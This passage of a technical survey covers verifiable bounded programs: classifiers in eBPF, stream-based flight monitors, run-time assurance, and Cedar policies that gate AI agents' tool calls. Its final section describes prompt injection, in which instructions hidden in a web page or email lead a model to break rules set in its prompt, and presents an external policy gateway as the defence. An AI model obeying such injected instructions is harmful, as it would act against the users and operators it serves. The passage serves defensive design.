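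*xTier* (Ramaswamy and Chen, 2026) splits a larger network in the same way. The network has 32 inputs, hidden layers of 192 and 96 units, and one output, for a total of 24,672 multiply-adds. It ranks memory pages by how much a program would gain if the kernel moved them to faster memory.

With the `bpf_loop` helper, even the 1,000-by-1,000 layer could pass the verifier, but it would still be too slow for most packet filtering. The network that Zhang and colleagues tested takes 3 to 5 microseconds per flow, or about 2.3 to 3.9 nanoseconds per multiply-add. At that rate, the layer's million multiply-adds would take 2.3 to 3.9 milliseconds. On a link carrying 300,000 packets a second, about 700 to 1,200 packets would arrive in that time.

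*Empowering machine-learning assisted kernel decisions with eBPFML* (Sodhi, Liargkovas and Kaffes, 2025) proposes new helpers for matrix multiplication that would use special circuits in recent processors. Each helper would have an upper limit on its running time, calculated from the size of the matrices, so the verifier could still bound the whole program's running time. In the paper's measurements, Intel's version of these circuits made inference 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. The helpers would allow larger models, but they would also move the arithmetic into unchecked code. Jia and colleagues criticised eBPF in general for relying on unchecked helpers.

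### Where the speed comes from

The classifiers run faster in eBPF than the same models in ordinary C programs outside the kernel:

| Classifier | In eBPF | In user space |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Bachl and colleagues | 152,274 packets per second | 125,420 packets per second |
| Tree with 97 nodes, Brodzik and colleagues | 115 nanoseconds per decision | 818 nanoseconds |
| Network with 113 parameters, Brodzik and colleagues | 220 nanoseconds per decision | 1,062 nanoseconds |
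| 8-bit network, Hara and Sasabe | keeps up with about 300,000 packets per second | about 200,000 on one processor core |

Brodzik and colleagues attribute the difference to the time it takes to send data out of the kernel and return a verdict. The arithmetic is almost identical. Hara and Kasahara's results support this explanation. They ran eBPF programs outside the kernel and gave them direct access to the network card, so the packets never passed through the kernel. The tree then handled 5.6 times as many packets as it did inside the kernel, and the neural network 2.7 times as many.

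The choice of where to run the model depends on more than speed. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends keeping the model in user space and having the kernel program only apply the model's decisions, for example by using a list of blocked addresses. This keeps the kernel program short and easy to verify, and the model can be as large as the hardware allows. But the verifier does not check the model's code, which may crash or return a result too late.

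### The proof holds for any weights

These programs usually read their weights from a map. Ramaswamy and Chen can install a retrained model without changing the eBPF program, and Zhang and colleagues can replace the weights while the detector is running. The verifier's proof therefore has to hold for whatever numbers the map contains.

If all the weights in the network that Zhang and colleagues built were set to zero, both outputs would be zero, and the program treats a tie as harmless traffic. It would let every attack through, but it would still terminate and stay within its memory. The proof of these two properties does not depend on the weights, so it does not show whether the verdicts are right. *NCCLbpf* (2026), which uses checked eBPF programs to tune communication between graphics processors, likewise lists "semantically incorrect decisions" among the problems its checker does not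 prevent.

When Hara and Sasabe tested their models on distinguishing six kinds of attack from normal traffic, both the decision tree and the neural network missed every web attack, although their overall accuracy was about 94%. The floating-point versions also missed them all, so the restricted language did not cause the failure. Hara and Sasabe suspect poorly chosen features or too few examples.

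High accuracy can hide such failures when some classes are rare. In one test of O2C, a tree of depth 10 identified 84% of objects correctly, but its average F1 score, with every type counted equally, was only 21% because it did badly on rare types. At depth 14, the average rose to 78%.

A wrong verdict also matters more when the program acts on it. Zhang and colleagues' detector blocks the sender of any flow it classifies as an attack, until the record expires. In their live test, it misclassified 5% of ordinary web flows. It also classifies a connection only after it closes, so an attacker can avoid a verdict by keeping the connection open. The sender controls all six of its inputs, which include packet lengths, timing and the destination port. Accuracy measured on recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would perform against an attacker who knows how it works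 and adjusts the traffic accordingly.

### What solvers can prove about the model itself

With the weights fixed, a solver can prove some statements about the classifier's verdicts. This is simple for a single tree. Suppose an operator wants to verify that the classifier never blocks packets under 100 bytes sent to port 22. Each leaf corresponds to a range for every feature, such as "port at most 80 and length above 400". The solver checks whether any leaf that blocks packets could apply to one of these protected packets. A tree like that of Bachl and colleagues has at most 1,000 leaves, so the check takes very little time.

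Because the features depend on each other, the solver may report a case that cannot happen, such as a flow whose first packet has 60 bytes and whose average packet size is 900 bytes. The operator has to add these dependencies to the formula, or the solver will fail to prove some true statements.

Forests are harder because the solver has to handle combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Hara and Kasahara's forest has five trees of depth up to 10, each with up to 1,024 leaves, which gives up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Most combinations are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions, and a good solver excludes large groups of them at once.

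In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the rest is linear arithmetic, for which there are efficient methods. The number of on-off patterns grows quickly:

| Network | Hidden units | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Brodzik and colleagues | 8 | 256 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
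| Ramaswamy and Chen | 288 | about 5 × 10⁸⁶ |

Solvers avoid most of these patterns by calculating intervals first and splitting into cases only where the intervals are too wide. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 10 and the output

```
y = ReLU(x - 4) - ReLU(x - 6)
```

The first term lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4, so intervals alone allow *y* to be as high as 6. Splitting the range of *x* at 4 and 6 gives a tighter bound. When *x* is below 4, *y* is 0; between 4 and 6, it is *x* − 4; and above 6, it is 2. The solver has therefore proved that *y* never exceeds 2. Intervals alone don't capture the relationship between the two terms, as was also the case with the two stack traces.

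Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. Their solver, Reluplex, could still prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, about the size of the network in xTier. Newer tools such as alpha-beta-CROWN can handle some networks with millions of weights, but mostly to prove a narrower property, that small changes to one particular input do not change the verdict. This property can hold even if the original verdict is wrong. A proof about the floating-point network also may not hold for the integer version in the kernel, since rounding can change a verdict.

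Without a formal definition of an attack, no solver can prove that a classifier catches every attack, and a developer who had such a definition could check traffic against it directly. Developers can still limit the damage from wrong verdicts. In xTier, fixed rules limit how often a page can move, how many pages can move in each period, and how full the fast memory may get, so a high score alone is not enough to move a page. Ramaswamy and Chen expect a bad score to lead mainly to a poor choice of pages rather than to too many moves.

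A guard on payments could similarly allow a payment only if a fixed rule and a learned classifier both approve it. If the rule limits payments to $1,000 a day, that limit holds whatever the classifier's weights are. A bad classifier could still block legitimate payments or approve fraudulent ones within the limit.

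## Flight monitors with memory bounds known in advance

A guard that enforces a daily payment limit has to store a running total. Monitors for aircraft and drones also have to store values, for example to detect that an aircraft has been flying too low for several readings in a row. If such a monitor ran out of memory in the air, it could fail at a dangerous moment or disturb the flight software around it. Engineers therefore write flight monitors in languages whose tools calculate before take-off how much memory a monitor will need.

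*LOLA* (D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2005) introduced one of these languages, originally for monitoring circuits and embedded systems. RTLola is its successor for real-time use. NASA uses a similar language, Copilot, for experimental drones and rovers. In all three, a monitor is a set of equations over streams. A stream is a sequence of values, such as altimeter readings, and the monitor evaluates each equation at most once per time step. Another tool, R2U2, uses logical formulas with time limits instead of equations. None of the four offers general loops.

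### Equations over sensor readings

Suppose an alarm should go off when a drone's altitude stays below 30 metres for three readings. In a simplified notation, the monitor is:

```
input altitude
low   = altitude < 30
alarm = low and low[-1, false] and low[-2, false]
```

The expression `low[-1, false]` stands for the previous value of `low`, or false if there is no previous value yet. With seven readings, the monitor computes:

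| Reading | Altitude | `low` | One step earlier | Two steps earlier | `alarm` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | 29 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | 28 | true | true | false | false |
| 4 | 31 | false | true | true | false |
| 5 | 27 | true | false | true | false |
| 6 | 26 | true | true | false | false |
| 7 | 25 | true | true | true | true |

The order in which the programmer writes the equations does not matter. The language's checker finds a valid order by building a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each stream to every stream its equation uses. Each arrow carries a number that gives the time offset:

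```
alarm -> low         0, -1, -2
low   -> altitude    0
```

The monitor must therefore compute `low` before `alarm`. If two streams each needed the other's current value, no order would work. The checker rejects any set of equations in which the offsets around a cycle add up to zero. This excludes `s = not s`, which has no solution, and `s = s and low`, which has two solutions whenever `low` is true. D'Angelo and colleagues note that their rule also rejects some well-defined specifications, such as `s = s and not s`, whose only solution is false.

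A stream may still refer to its own past, because the monitor has already computed those values. The alarm could use a counter instead:

```
count = if altitude < 30 then count[-1, 0] + 1 else 0
alarm = count >= 3
```

### Adding up the memory

The dependency graph also gives the memory bound. For each stream, the checker finds the largest number of steps that any equation looks back, then adds these numbers up. The first version of the alarm looks back two steps on `low` and none on `altitude`, so the monitor keeps two past values of one bit each. If the programmer had applied the test directly to `altitude[-1]` and `altitude[-2]`, the monitor would keep two past altitudes, or 64 bits with 32-bit numbers.

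The version with the counter needs only one past value, even if the rule requires 300 low readings instead of three. But the counter has to be large enough not to overflow. An unsigned 8-bit counter goes from 255 back to 0, so if the drone stayed low for 256 readings, the alarm would switch off for three readings, even though the memory bound would still be correct.

Lola also allows equations to refer to future values, so the monitor has to wait for them. Waiting one step takes a fixed amount of memory. With an equation such as `ok = landed or (airborne and ok[+1, false])`, though, the monitor may have to keep an unresolved equation for every step until the aircraft lands. A checker can find such cases by looking for cycles with a positive total offset. When D'Angelo and colleagues analysed specifications from the chip-design company Synopsys, a large majority needed only a fixed amount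 of memory. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), a later case study on German research drones, found that specifications of this kind were sufficient for monitoring in flight.

Many rules cover a period of time rather than a fixed number of readings. An average over the last five seconds at 10 readings per second covers 5 × 10 = 50 values, or 200 bytes at four bytes each. If the sensor's rate can vary, there may be no limit on the number of values. RTLola therefore computes such averages at a fixed rate. If the monitor updates the average once per second, it can store ten numbers, a sum and a count for each of the last five seconds, however many readings arrive. The method also works for minimums and maximums, but not for a median, which cannot be computed from separate summaries of each second.

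Some rules have no fixed memory bound. To check that every request receives an answer within a second, a monitor may have to store the arrival time of every open request, and any number could arrive in that second. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), RTLola rejects such rules and offers approximations that use constant memory.

R2U2's formulas set a time limit on every condition. For example, a formula might require the altitude to stay below 30 metres from the current step to two steps later. In the table, this holds at reading 5, but the monitor can only confirm it at reading 7. Nested limits add up, so "within 50 steps, a period begins in which the altitude stays above 30 metres for two more steps" can take 52 steps to decide. The longest possible delay and the number of intermediate results that the monitor may have to store are therefore known before flight. *Formalizing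 MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) expresses the underlying logic in a proof assistant and cites uses of R2U2 on small satellites and drones.

### Where the simple bound stops working

Real sensors do not all report at the same time. In RTLola, an equation may be evaluated only when a certain input arrives or condition holds, so another equation could try to read a value that does not exist. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one stream has a value only when `a > 4` and another reads it whenever `a > 3`. The read would fail when `a` is 4, so the checker rejects the specification.

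No algorithm can decide in general whether one condition implies another, so RTLola's checker mostly compares the text of the conditions. If the second stream read the first only when `a > 5`, the access would be safe, but comparing the text cannot show that. The programmer can use the same condition in both places or ask for the most recent value, with a default in case there is none.

Memory is harder to bound when a monitor tracks each nearby aircraft separately, because it needs more as more aircraft appear. According to the tutorial, no bound can be given in advance. RTLola lets the programmer create a set of streams for each new aircraft and delete those streams when, for example, no position has arrived for ten seconds. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) shows that guaranteeing the absence of run-time errors becomes undecidable with this extension, and proposes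 a type system that accepts only some of the safe specifications. A designer can restore a fixed bound by limiting the monitor to, say, 20 aircraft, but then has to decide which ones it should ignore.

### From equations to C code and circuits

A bound on the equations is of little use if the program on the aircraft does something else. Copilot translates its equations into C code that contains no loops or recursion. It stores past values in ring buffers, which are arrays of fixed length in which each new value replaces the oldest. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use a thermostat as an example. Slightly simplified, its C code does the following at each step:

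```
average = (s[0] + s[1] + s[2] + s[3] + s[4]) / 5
if average < 18, call heaton
if average > 21, call heatoff
s[i] = new temperature
i = (i + 1) % 5
```

The buffer starts with five values of 19.5 degrees. A reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the next step calls `heatoff`.

Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier to check the translation. It first proves that the buffers and the equations start with the same values. It then uses an SMT solver to prove that if they agree at any step, they still agree one step later and call the same functions. Together, these proofs cover a flight of any length. The thermostat requires 44 small proofs, of which 30 show that the code never reads or writes outside the array.

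The tool checks each generated program separately instead of proving the whole compiler correct. It took just under a year to develop and found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, the equations defined the sign of zero as 0, but the C code returned 1. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed could have treated level flight as a climb.

CopilotVerifier also rejects some correct programs. One example reads a two-element array at positions that alternate between 1 and 0. The tool starts from an arbitrary buffer, so it cannot rule out other positions, and the programmer has to state as an assumption that the position is always 0 or 1. The components that must be trusted include the C compiler, a model of the compiler's intermediate code, and the functions that respond to an alarm. The tool analyses code compiled without optimisation, while the code on the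 aircraft may be optimised.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. However, the team relied on random tests and measurements rather than a proof for the limits on time and memory.

RTLola can translate a monitor into Rust or into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip with configurable wiring. A monitor on its own chip shares no processor time or memory with the flight software. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes three monitors built for a research helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. Each needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts. One checked twelve edges of a geofence, the boundary of the permitted flight area, in parallel.

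In tests on recorded data, the geofence monitor detected all twelve crossings in one mission. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test flight of RTLola on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. The monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station and did not act on its own.

### Handing over control in time

Stopping the program, as Schneider's simplest monitors do, is rarely safe in flight. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture instead gives the monitor a second controller to switch to. The main controller can be complex or learned, and does not need to be verified. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and may only level the aircraft or turn it around. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes switching back once the system is safe and stable. In aviation, this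 kind of arrangement is called run-time assurance.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Take the rule about three readings below 30 metres, at 10 readings per second. The third low reading can come up to 0.3 seconds after the drone passes 30 metres. Suppose the backup then accelerates upwards at 10 metres per second squared. From a descent speed *v*, it loses another *v*²/20 metres before the drone stops descending:

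| Descent speed | Lost before the alarm | Lost during recovery | Height left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 5 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 20 m | 4 m |
| 25 m/s | 7.5 m | 31.25 m | none, the drone hits the ground |

At 25 metres per second, the drone crashes even though the monitor works as specified. A safe rule has to account for speed, or simulate what would happen if the backup took over now.

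Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used such a simulation on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path over a fixed period if it began a level 180-degree turn immediately. It then finds the smallest safety margin *h* along that path. Instead of switching abruptly, it mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

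```
command = (1 - w) × pilot + w × backup,   where w = e^(-b × h)
```

The constant *b* determines how early the backup begins to matter. If *b* is 1, the backup's weight is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and 100% when no margin is left. The prediction covers a fixed period, so it can run in a fixed number of steps and does not need an open-ended loop.

In September 2024, the researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails in five flights with 14 test scenarios. The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In a test that limited acceleration to between 0.2 and 4 g, the measured acceleration exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a delay.

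The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point with no wind. The flights are good evidence that the method tolerates the differences between this model and real flight, at least in the conditions tested. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers because Guardrails supervised a human pilot, though it would treat an AI's commands the same way.

Run-time assurance has also been flight-tested with neural networks. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a test by Cofer and colleagues with a collision-avoidance network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting the main controller include large pretrained models that interpret images, reason and plan. A monitor with a fixed limit on computation would calculate which states the aircraft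 could reach next and switch away from the main controller if any were unsafe.

### When the readings come from a learned system

The monitor's checks depend on accurate data about the aircraft's position. A learned controller can make bad decisions without affecting the altimeter, but a learned vision system may supply the positions that the monitor checks, so its errors can make those checks unreliable.

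TaxiNet is a neural network for steering an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres off but TaxiNet estimates 0.4 metres. A monitor that checks this estimate against the 1.5-metre limit raises no alarm, even if its code is proved correct. Switching to a backup controller would not help if it uses the same estimate.

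Such errors occur, at least in simulation. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found starting positions from which TaxiNet's estimates led the aircraft off the runway. One cause was the position of the camera, which captures more of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline than when it is right of it.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the worst case, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrary. No controller can stay on the line if its only information about the line may be arbitrarily wrong, so a proof that the whole system is safe needs an assumption about the network's errors. Someone has to check that assumption with other evidence.

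A monitor can check one sensor against another, independent sensor. The RTLola monitors for the German helicopter compared GPS with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration. In one test, people pushed a vehicle carrying a GPS receiver by hand around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals disturbed the speed readings. On this data, the checks on GPS alone raised 113 alarms, and the comparison between the two sensors raised another 36.

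Setting the tolerance for a comparison between sensors is difficult. One of the example rules calculates position from acceleration and raises an alarm if the result differs from GPS by more than half a metre. A constant error of only 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds, so the alarm would soon go off even if GPS was correct. The full specification compares average speeds over ten seconds instead. A disagreement also does not show which sensor is wrong.

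Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio in a system called ADS-B, and an attacker can broadcast false positions. The aviation standard for avoiding collisions already requires comparing these broadcasts with a second sensor that actively searches for nearby aircraft. Baumeister and colleagues wrote an RTLola specification that makes this comparison.

A stricter solution is to keep learned perception out of the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for cars in which a separate safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, for example, detection is guaranteed at 50 metres for obstacles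 at least 0.7 metres high. The car can then limit its speed so that it always has room to stop.

This layer detects only that an obstacle exists, and in the original design it can respond only with a full stop, so it may stop the car for an object beside the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use lane boundaries from a neural network, which safety standards normally prohibit, and they derive conditions under which the guarantee provably still holds. For example, they allow a network that neither uses the monitored obstacle detector's output nor supplies its input. The network and the detector may still share a sensor, so a single fault such as a dirty lens could affect both. The conditions on how faults spread become part of the trusted base.

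Where no second sensor is available, a monitor can check whether a network's outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two extra numbers allow a check. The monitor finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and rejects the result if the differences are too large for the network's stated uncertainty.

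In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could produce that image of a runway with the known dimensions, so the check caught the error. When the researchers introduced the same error across their 1,261 validation images, the check clearly separated the wrong results from the normal ones. They ran this test on a dataset of images, not in flight, and with only one kind of artificial error.

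The check fails if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated. A network could place every corner exactly where it would appear from 20 metres higher, and the monitor would then find a good fit for the wrong altitude. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal features, which might reveal an error that its outputs do not. A radar altimeter could catch the 20-metre error more directly, because it measures height without using the camera.

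## Cedar, a loop-free policy language that gates the tool calls of AI agents

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for authorization, which means deciding who may do what in a system with many users. An application describes a request, and Cedar answers "allow" or "deny". Unlike a flight monitor written in RTLola or Copilot, which can store past readings, a Cedar policy stores nothing, so each request starts from scratch. Its designers intended it for ordinary applications, but by November 2026 both AWS and the chip company NVIDIA had chosen it to control AI agents.

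Programmers often write authorization rules directly into an application's code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do list program that refuses access unless the user is an administrator, owns the list, or belongs to one of two groups. The code has four nested conditions, and one missing "not" could give the wrong people access. An auditor has to read the program to find such a mistake. With Cedar, programmers write the rules as separate policies, and the application consults them through a single call that stays the same when the rules change.

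### How Cedar decides a request

Every request names a principal (who is asking), an action, and a resource (what the action applies to). It also has a context, which holds other facts such as the time or an amount of money. A shop might have these two policies:

```
permit (principal in Team::"support",
        action == Action::"refund",
        resource)
when   { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal in Team::"trainees",
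        action == Action::"refund",
        resource);
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. It denies everything else:

| Who asks | Refund | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker | $120 | allow | The permit policy matches |
| Support worker | $800 | deny | No permit policy matches |
| Trainee on the support team | $120 | deny | The forbid policy overrides the permit policy |
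| Warehouse worker | $120 | deny | No permit policy matches |

Forbid policies override permit policies, so adding a forbid policy can never allow anything new, just as an extra seccomp filter can only tighten the restrictions on a process. A security team can therefore add one without reading the other policies. Policies also have no side effects, so they cannot change data or influence one another, and Cedar reaches the same decision whatever order it evaluates them in.

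A policy can fail while it runs, for example by reading an attribute that the resource does not have. Cedar then ignores that policy and decides using the others. This is harmless for a permit policy, but ignoring a forbid policy removes a protection. Suppose a third policy forbids refunds on disputed orders, but its author typed `resource.dispute` instead of `resource.disputed`. The policy fails on every request, and refunds on disputed orders go through.

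Cedar's validator finds such mistakes in advance. It compares each policy with a schema, which lists the possible actions, the types of principals and resources, and their attributes. It rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that the attribute is present. Validation is optional, so an operator who skips it may still deploy policies with these mistakes.

### Where the loops went

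Cedar has no general loops. Most of its operations, such as comparing two numbers, take constant time. Operations that go through a collection, such as searching a list of product types, take time proportional to the collection's size. A policy therefore usually runs in linear time. The worst case is quadratic, because a policy can test whether one set contains every element of another. For two sets of 1,000 elements, this test could take a million comparisons.

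A Cedar policy can check membership in nested groups without a loop. In Cedar's formal definition, the data already list every group each person belongs to, directly or indirectly. If the trainees belong to a regional team and the regional team belongs to support, the policy only has to look for support in a trainee's list. The code that prepares the data builds that list by following memberships from group to group. In Rego, an older and more expressive policy language, a policy can follow the memberships itself.

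Other omissions also leave work to the application. In the version that Cutler and colleagues described, a policy could multiply a number only by a constant, so the application had to supply the product for a rule about price times quantity. Text matching was limited to simple wildcards.

A large system may have thousands of policies, and Cedar avoids evaluating all of them by indexing each one under the principal and resource it names. Suppose a person belongs to three groups and requests a document that is inside two folders. A relevant policy can name the person, one of the three groups, or no principal, which makes five possibilities. It can also name the document, one of the two folders, or no resource, which makes four. However many policies the system has, Cedar looks up only these 5 × 4 = 20 combinations and evaluates the policies it finds there.

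### A proved model and a tested program

Cedar's developers wrote the core of the language twice, in Lean as a specification and in Rust for production use. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the Lean version and 15,693 for the Rust version, which includes optimisations and helpful error messages.

They proved seven properties of the Lean model. The first three are the rules illustrated in the table: a matching forbid policy always leads to a denial, a request that no permit policy matches is denied, and every allowed request matches some permit policy. The fourth is that reordering or duplicating policies doesn't change the decision, and the fifth is that evaluating only the relevant policies gives the same decision as evaluating them all. The sixth is that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, provided the application's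 data fit the schema. The seventh is that every function in the model terminates.

Lean required the termination proofs, and while writing them the developers found a case in which the validator, as first defined, would have run forever. They thought tests were unlikely to have found it. They found three more bugs in the validator while attempting other proofs.

These proofs are about the Lean model, but customers run the Rust program, so the developers use differential random testing to test whether the two agree. A test program generates millions of policies, sets of data and requests, gives them to both versions, and reports any disagreement. Purely random inputs would mostly refer to attributes that do not exist, so they would test little besides the error handling. The generator therefore usually creates a schema first, then data that fit it, and then policies and requests about those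 data. Each test runs for six hours a day.

This and other kinds of random testing found 21 bugs. Comparing the Rust authorizer and validator with their Lean models revealed ten, including one in an outside package for reading IP addresses, which the developers later replaced with their own code. Another eight came from testing the parser, which turns a policy's text into a data structure, and the formatter, which tidies that text.

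The parser has no Lean model. The developers test it by printing a policy as text, parsing the text, and comparing the result with the original. This test finds many errors, but it would still pass if the parser and the printer mishandled a keyword in the same way.

Cedar's trusted base therefore includes the Rust program, its parser, the Rust compiler and the application that supplies the facts. Keel's researchers went further and proved that their C code agrees with their Lean version. Disselkoen and colleagues judged in 2024 that tools for proving Rust programs correct could not yet handle code like Cedar's. Testing against a proved model is weaker evidence than a proof, but it let them write ordinary Rust and still catch errors that code reviews and unit tests had missed.

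### Exact answers about every possible request

A reviewer mainly wants to know what a set of policies allows. Cedar's symbolic compiler makes it possible to check this for all requests by translating every valid policy into a formula for an SMT solver. Testing individual requests cannot cover them all, because a request can contain text of any length, so there are infinitely many. Cedar's designers chose the language's features so that the formula always belongs to a decidable part of logic, for which some method always finds the answer.

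The translation is also exact. If Cedar's analysis tool confirms that a property holds, no request can violate it. If the tool reports a violation, then according to AWS at least one real request causes it. The Linux verifier aims only for the first guarantee, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* contains an example that is easy to misread. A shop gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. With *q* for the quantity and *L* for "the order includes a limited edition", the two versions are:

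```
old:   q >= 50   and not  L
new:   q >= 50   and not (L and q > 200)
```

The edit adds a condition, so it may look stricter. To find out, the solver looks for an order that the new version allows and the old one blocks. The new version requires *q* to be at least 50. *L* must be true, or the old version would have allowed the order too. Since *L* is true, the new version allows the order only if *q* is at most 200. Every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items meets these conditions, including one of 73 items:

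| Order | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 73 ordinary items | discount | discount |
| 30 limited-edition items | no discount | no discount |
| 73 limited-edition items | no discount | discount |
| 250 limited-edition items | no discount | no discount |

The solver also looks for an order that the old version allows and the new one blocks. The old version allows only orders for which *L* is false, while the new one blocks an order of 50 or more only if *L* is true. No order meets both conditions, so the edit makes the policy strictly more permissive. The tool reports this for the discount policy and reports that the refund policy, which the edit did not touch, is equivalent to the old one. The shop still has to decide whether it wants to give more discounts.

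Whether two sets of policies are equivalent can also depend on how the schema groups actions. Cutler and colleagues replaced one policy that applied to any action in a list, such as "write" and "triage" in a code repository, with a separate policy for each action. The two versions are equivalent as long as no listed action has others grouped under it. If the schema later adds an action under "write", the original policy covers it but the replacements, which test for exact equality, do not, and the solver detected this difference.

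Nested groups were the hardest part to translate. Cedar does not allow groups to contain each other in a circle, so the condition "A is in B and B is in A" can never hold for two different groups. A solver that is not given this rule will report a violation that cannot happen. But the general rule "no group contains itself" is a statement about all possible groups, and formulas with such statements are undecidable in general.

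Cutler and colleagues got around this by using Cedar's lack of loops. A policy without loops can refer to only a fixed number of people, groups and resources, which can be identified from its text. The compiler therefore adds the rule only for those, in this case A and B. This is enough to rule out every false alarm, and the formula stays decidable. By 2024 they had proved on paper that the translation is exact, and a machine-checked proof was under way. An answer also depends on the solver being correct.

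Rego is more expressive than Cedar but does not support this kind of analysis. It is based on Datalog, a logic programming language, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

### The 2024 measurements

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, a system that derives permissions from relationships such as "owner of" or "member of". They wrote the rules of three example applications in all three languages: document sharing, code hosting and the to-do list. On average across the sizes they tested, Cedar's median decision was 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego's, depending on the application. These are the times for document sharing, in microseconds:

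| | Median, 5 users, groups, folders and documents each | Median, 50 of each | 99% of decisions finish within, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

The comparison favours Cedar in some ways. Most of the researchers worked at AWS. They measured decisions with all the data already in memory, and OpenFGA's developers told them that its in-memory store is mainly for debugging and is not optimised. Cedar's data already included the group memberships, while Rego had to work them out during each decision. Rego scales much better if the application does this beforehand. The tests used Cedar 3.0.1, while Cedar's reference guide now describes version 4.5. The small increase from 4 to 5 microseconds probably matters more than the ratios, because it supports the claim that decision times are predictable. For an AI agent, which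 may wait seconds for a language model, even Rego's times would hardly matter.

Translating and solving an equivalence question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The to-do list took longest, at about 120 milliseconds. The solver runs when someone edits the policies, not during a decision, so it is fast enough to check every edit. It would be far too slow for a kernel deciding what to do with a packet.

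### A gate between the agent and its tools

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running AI agents. An ordinary program turns the language model's text into tool calls, and AgentCore can route these calls through a gateway that is separate from the agent and the tools. Once an operator attaches a set of Cedar policies to the gateway, it checks each call against them and blocks any call the policies do not permit. In each check, the user is the principal, the tool is the action, and the call's arguments are part of the context.

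The gateway's location matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. If a rule such as "never refund more than 500 dollars" is in the model's prompt, the model may follow the attacker's instructions instead. The gateway checks the same rule against the call itself, so the rule applies however the attacker manipulated the model. AWS recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor for this reason.

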